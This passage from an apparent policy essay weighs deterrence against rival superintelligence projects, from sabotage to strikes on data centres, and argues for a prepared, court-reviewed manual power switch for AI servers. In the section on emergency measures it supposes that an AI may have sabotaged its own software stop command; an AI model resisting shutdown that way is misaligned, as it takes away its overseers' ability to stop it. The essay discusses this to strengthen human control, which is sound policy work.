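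The proposal describes responses that escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Some of these would deny power, for example by disrupting a data centre's electricity supply. To keep a crisis from turning into a war, Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to publicise their readiness to respond, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need bombs, and build data centres far from cities. They also want to stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to groups that deterrence might not restrain.

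*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several conditions that must hold for the threat to work: clear limits that rivals can monitor, a believable ability and willingness to act, and a penalty large enough to matter. A power cut may be too small a penalty, because a state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might accept losing a data centre for a few months.

Detection is a serious weakness. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether states could see a rival's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm inside it. States could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

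Cutting off another state's machines could also escalate a conflict. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a race for superintelligence could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules would be much less clear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that even past sabotage mostly took place in wartime. Starting with milder attacks might reduce the danger by giving the other side time to back down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that a state may need these milder steps because it can't be sure which attacks will work. But each failed attempt would give the target a reason to add generators or move its chips.

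*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better chips and algorithms will weaken the threat over time. If the computing needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a project that filled the region's 100 MW data centre today would need only about 3 MW in five years. Its owners could split it among several ordinary buildings, and attackers would have to find them all. The paper also argues that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it, since rules can't deter a leader who doesn't know them.

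Supporters reply that the alternative may be worse. RAND researchers have called such threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds that a state trying to dominate all the others is the real aggressor, and that views of what counts as aggression will change with the technology, as they did with nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it doesn't help a government tell which data centre to attack. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so the objections to MAIM are not by themselves a reason to let the race continue.

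### The case for a limited, prepared cut

The best argument for keeping power denial available is that cuts can be much smaller. If the owner of the region's data centre had installed a separate manual switch for its AI servers, practised locking out the generators, and moved hospital and banking software to another building, power to the AI servers could be cut while every home, hospital and pumping station kept its electricity.

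Suppose the machines could kill 1,000 people, and cutting power to a single site had a 50% chance of stopping them. If one cut in ten caused a death, cutting would save lives on average even if just 1 alarm in 4,000 were real. The owner would lose money, but could restart the servers the next day if the alarm proved false. Officials could therefore act early, before the software had spread, when a cut to a single site is most likely to succeed.

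Other emergency measures have worse drawbacks than cutting power and networks. An AI may have sabotaged its software stop command, bombing destroys equipment and evidence, and an electromagnetic pulse could do more harm than the AI. A government without a more limited option might use one of these measures in a panic, or do nothing until the problem had spread.

A criminal or hostile state could use a prepared switch to shut down a company, and a government could use it to silence critics. These risks would be lower if the switch required two people in the building to operate it, was kept off every network, and had each use reviewed by a court within days. Participants in two of RAND's exercises raised similar concerns about security and civil rights.

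The switch would also need regular tests under full load, because staff may otherwise discover during an emergency that a forgotten generator has started. An AI company with several sites could move its users to another site for an hour during each test.
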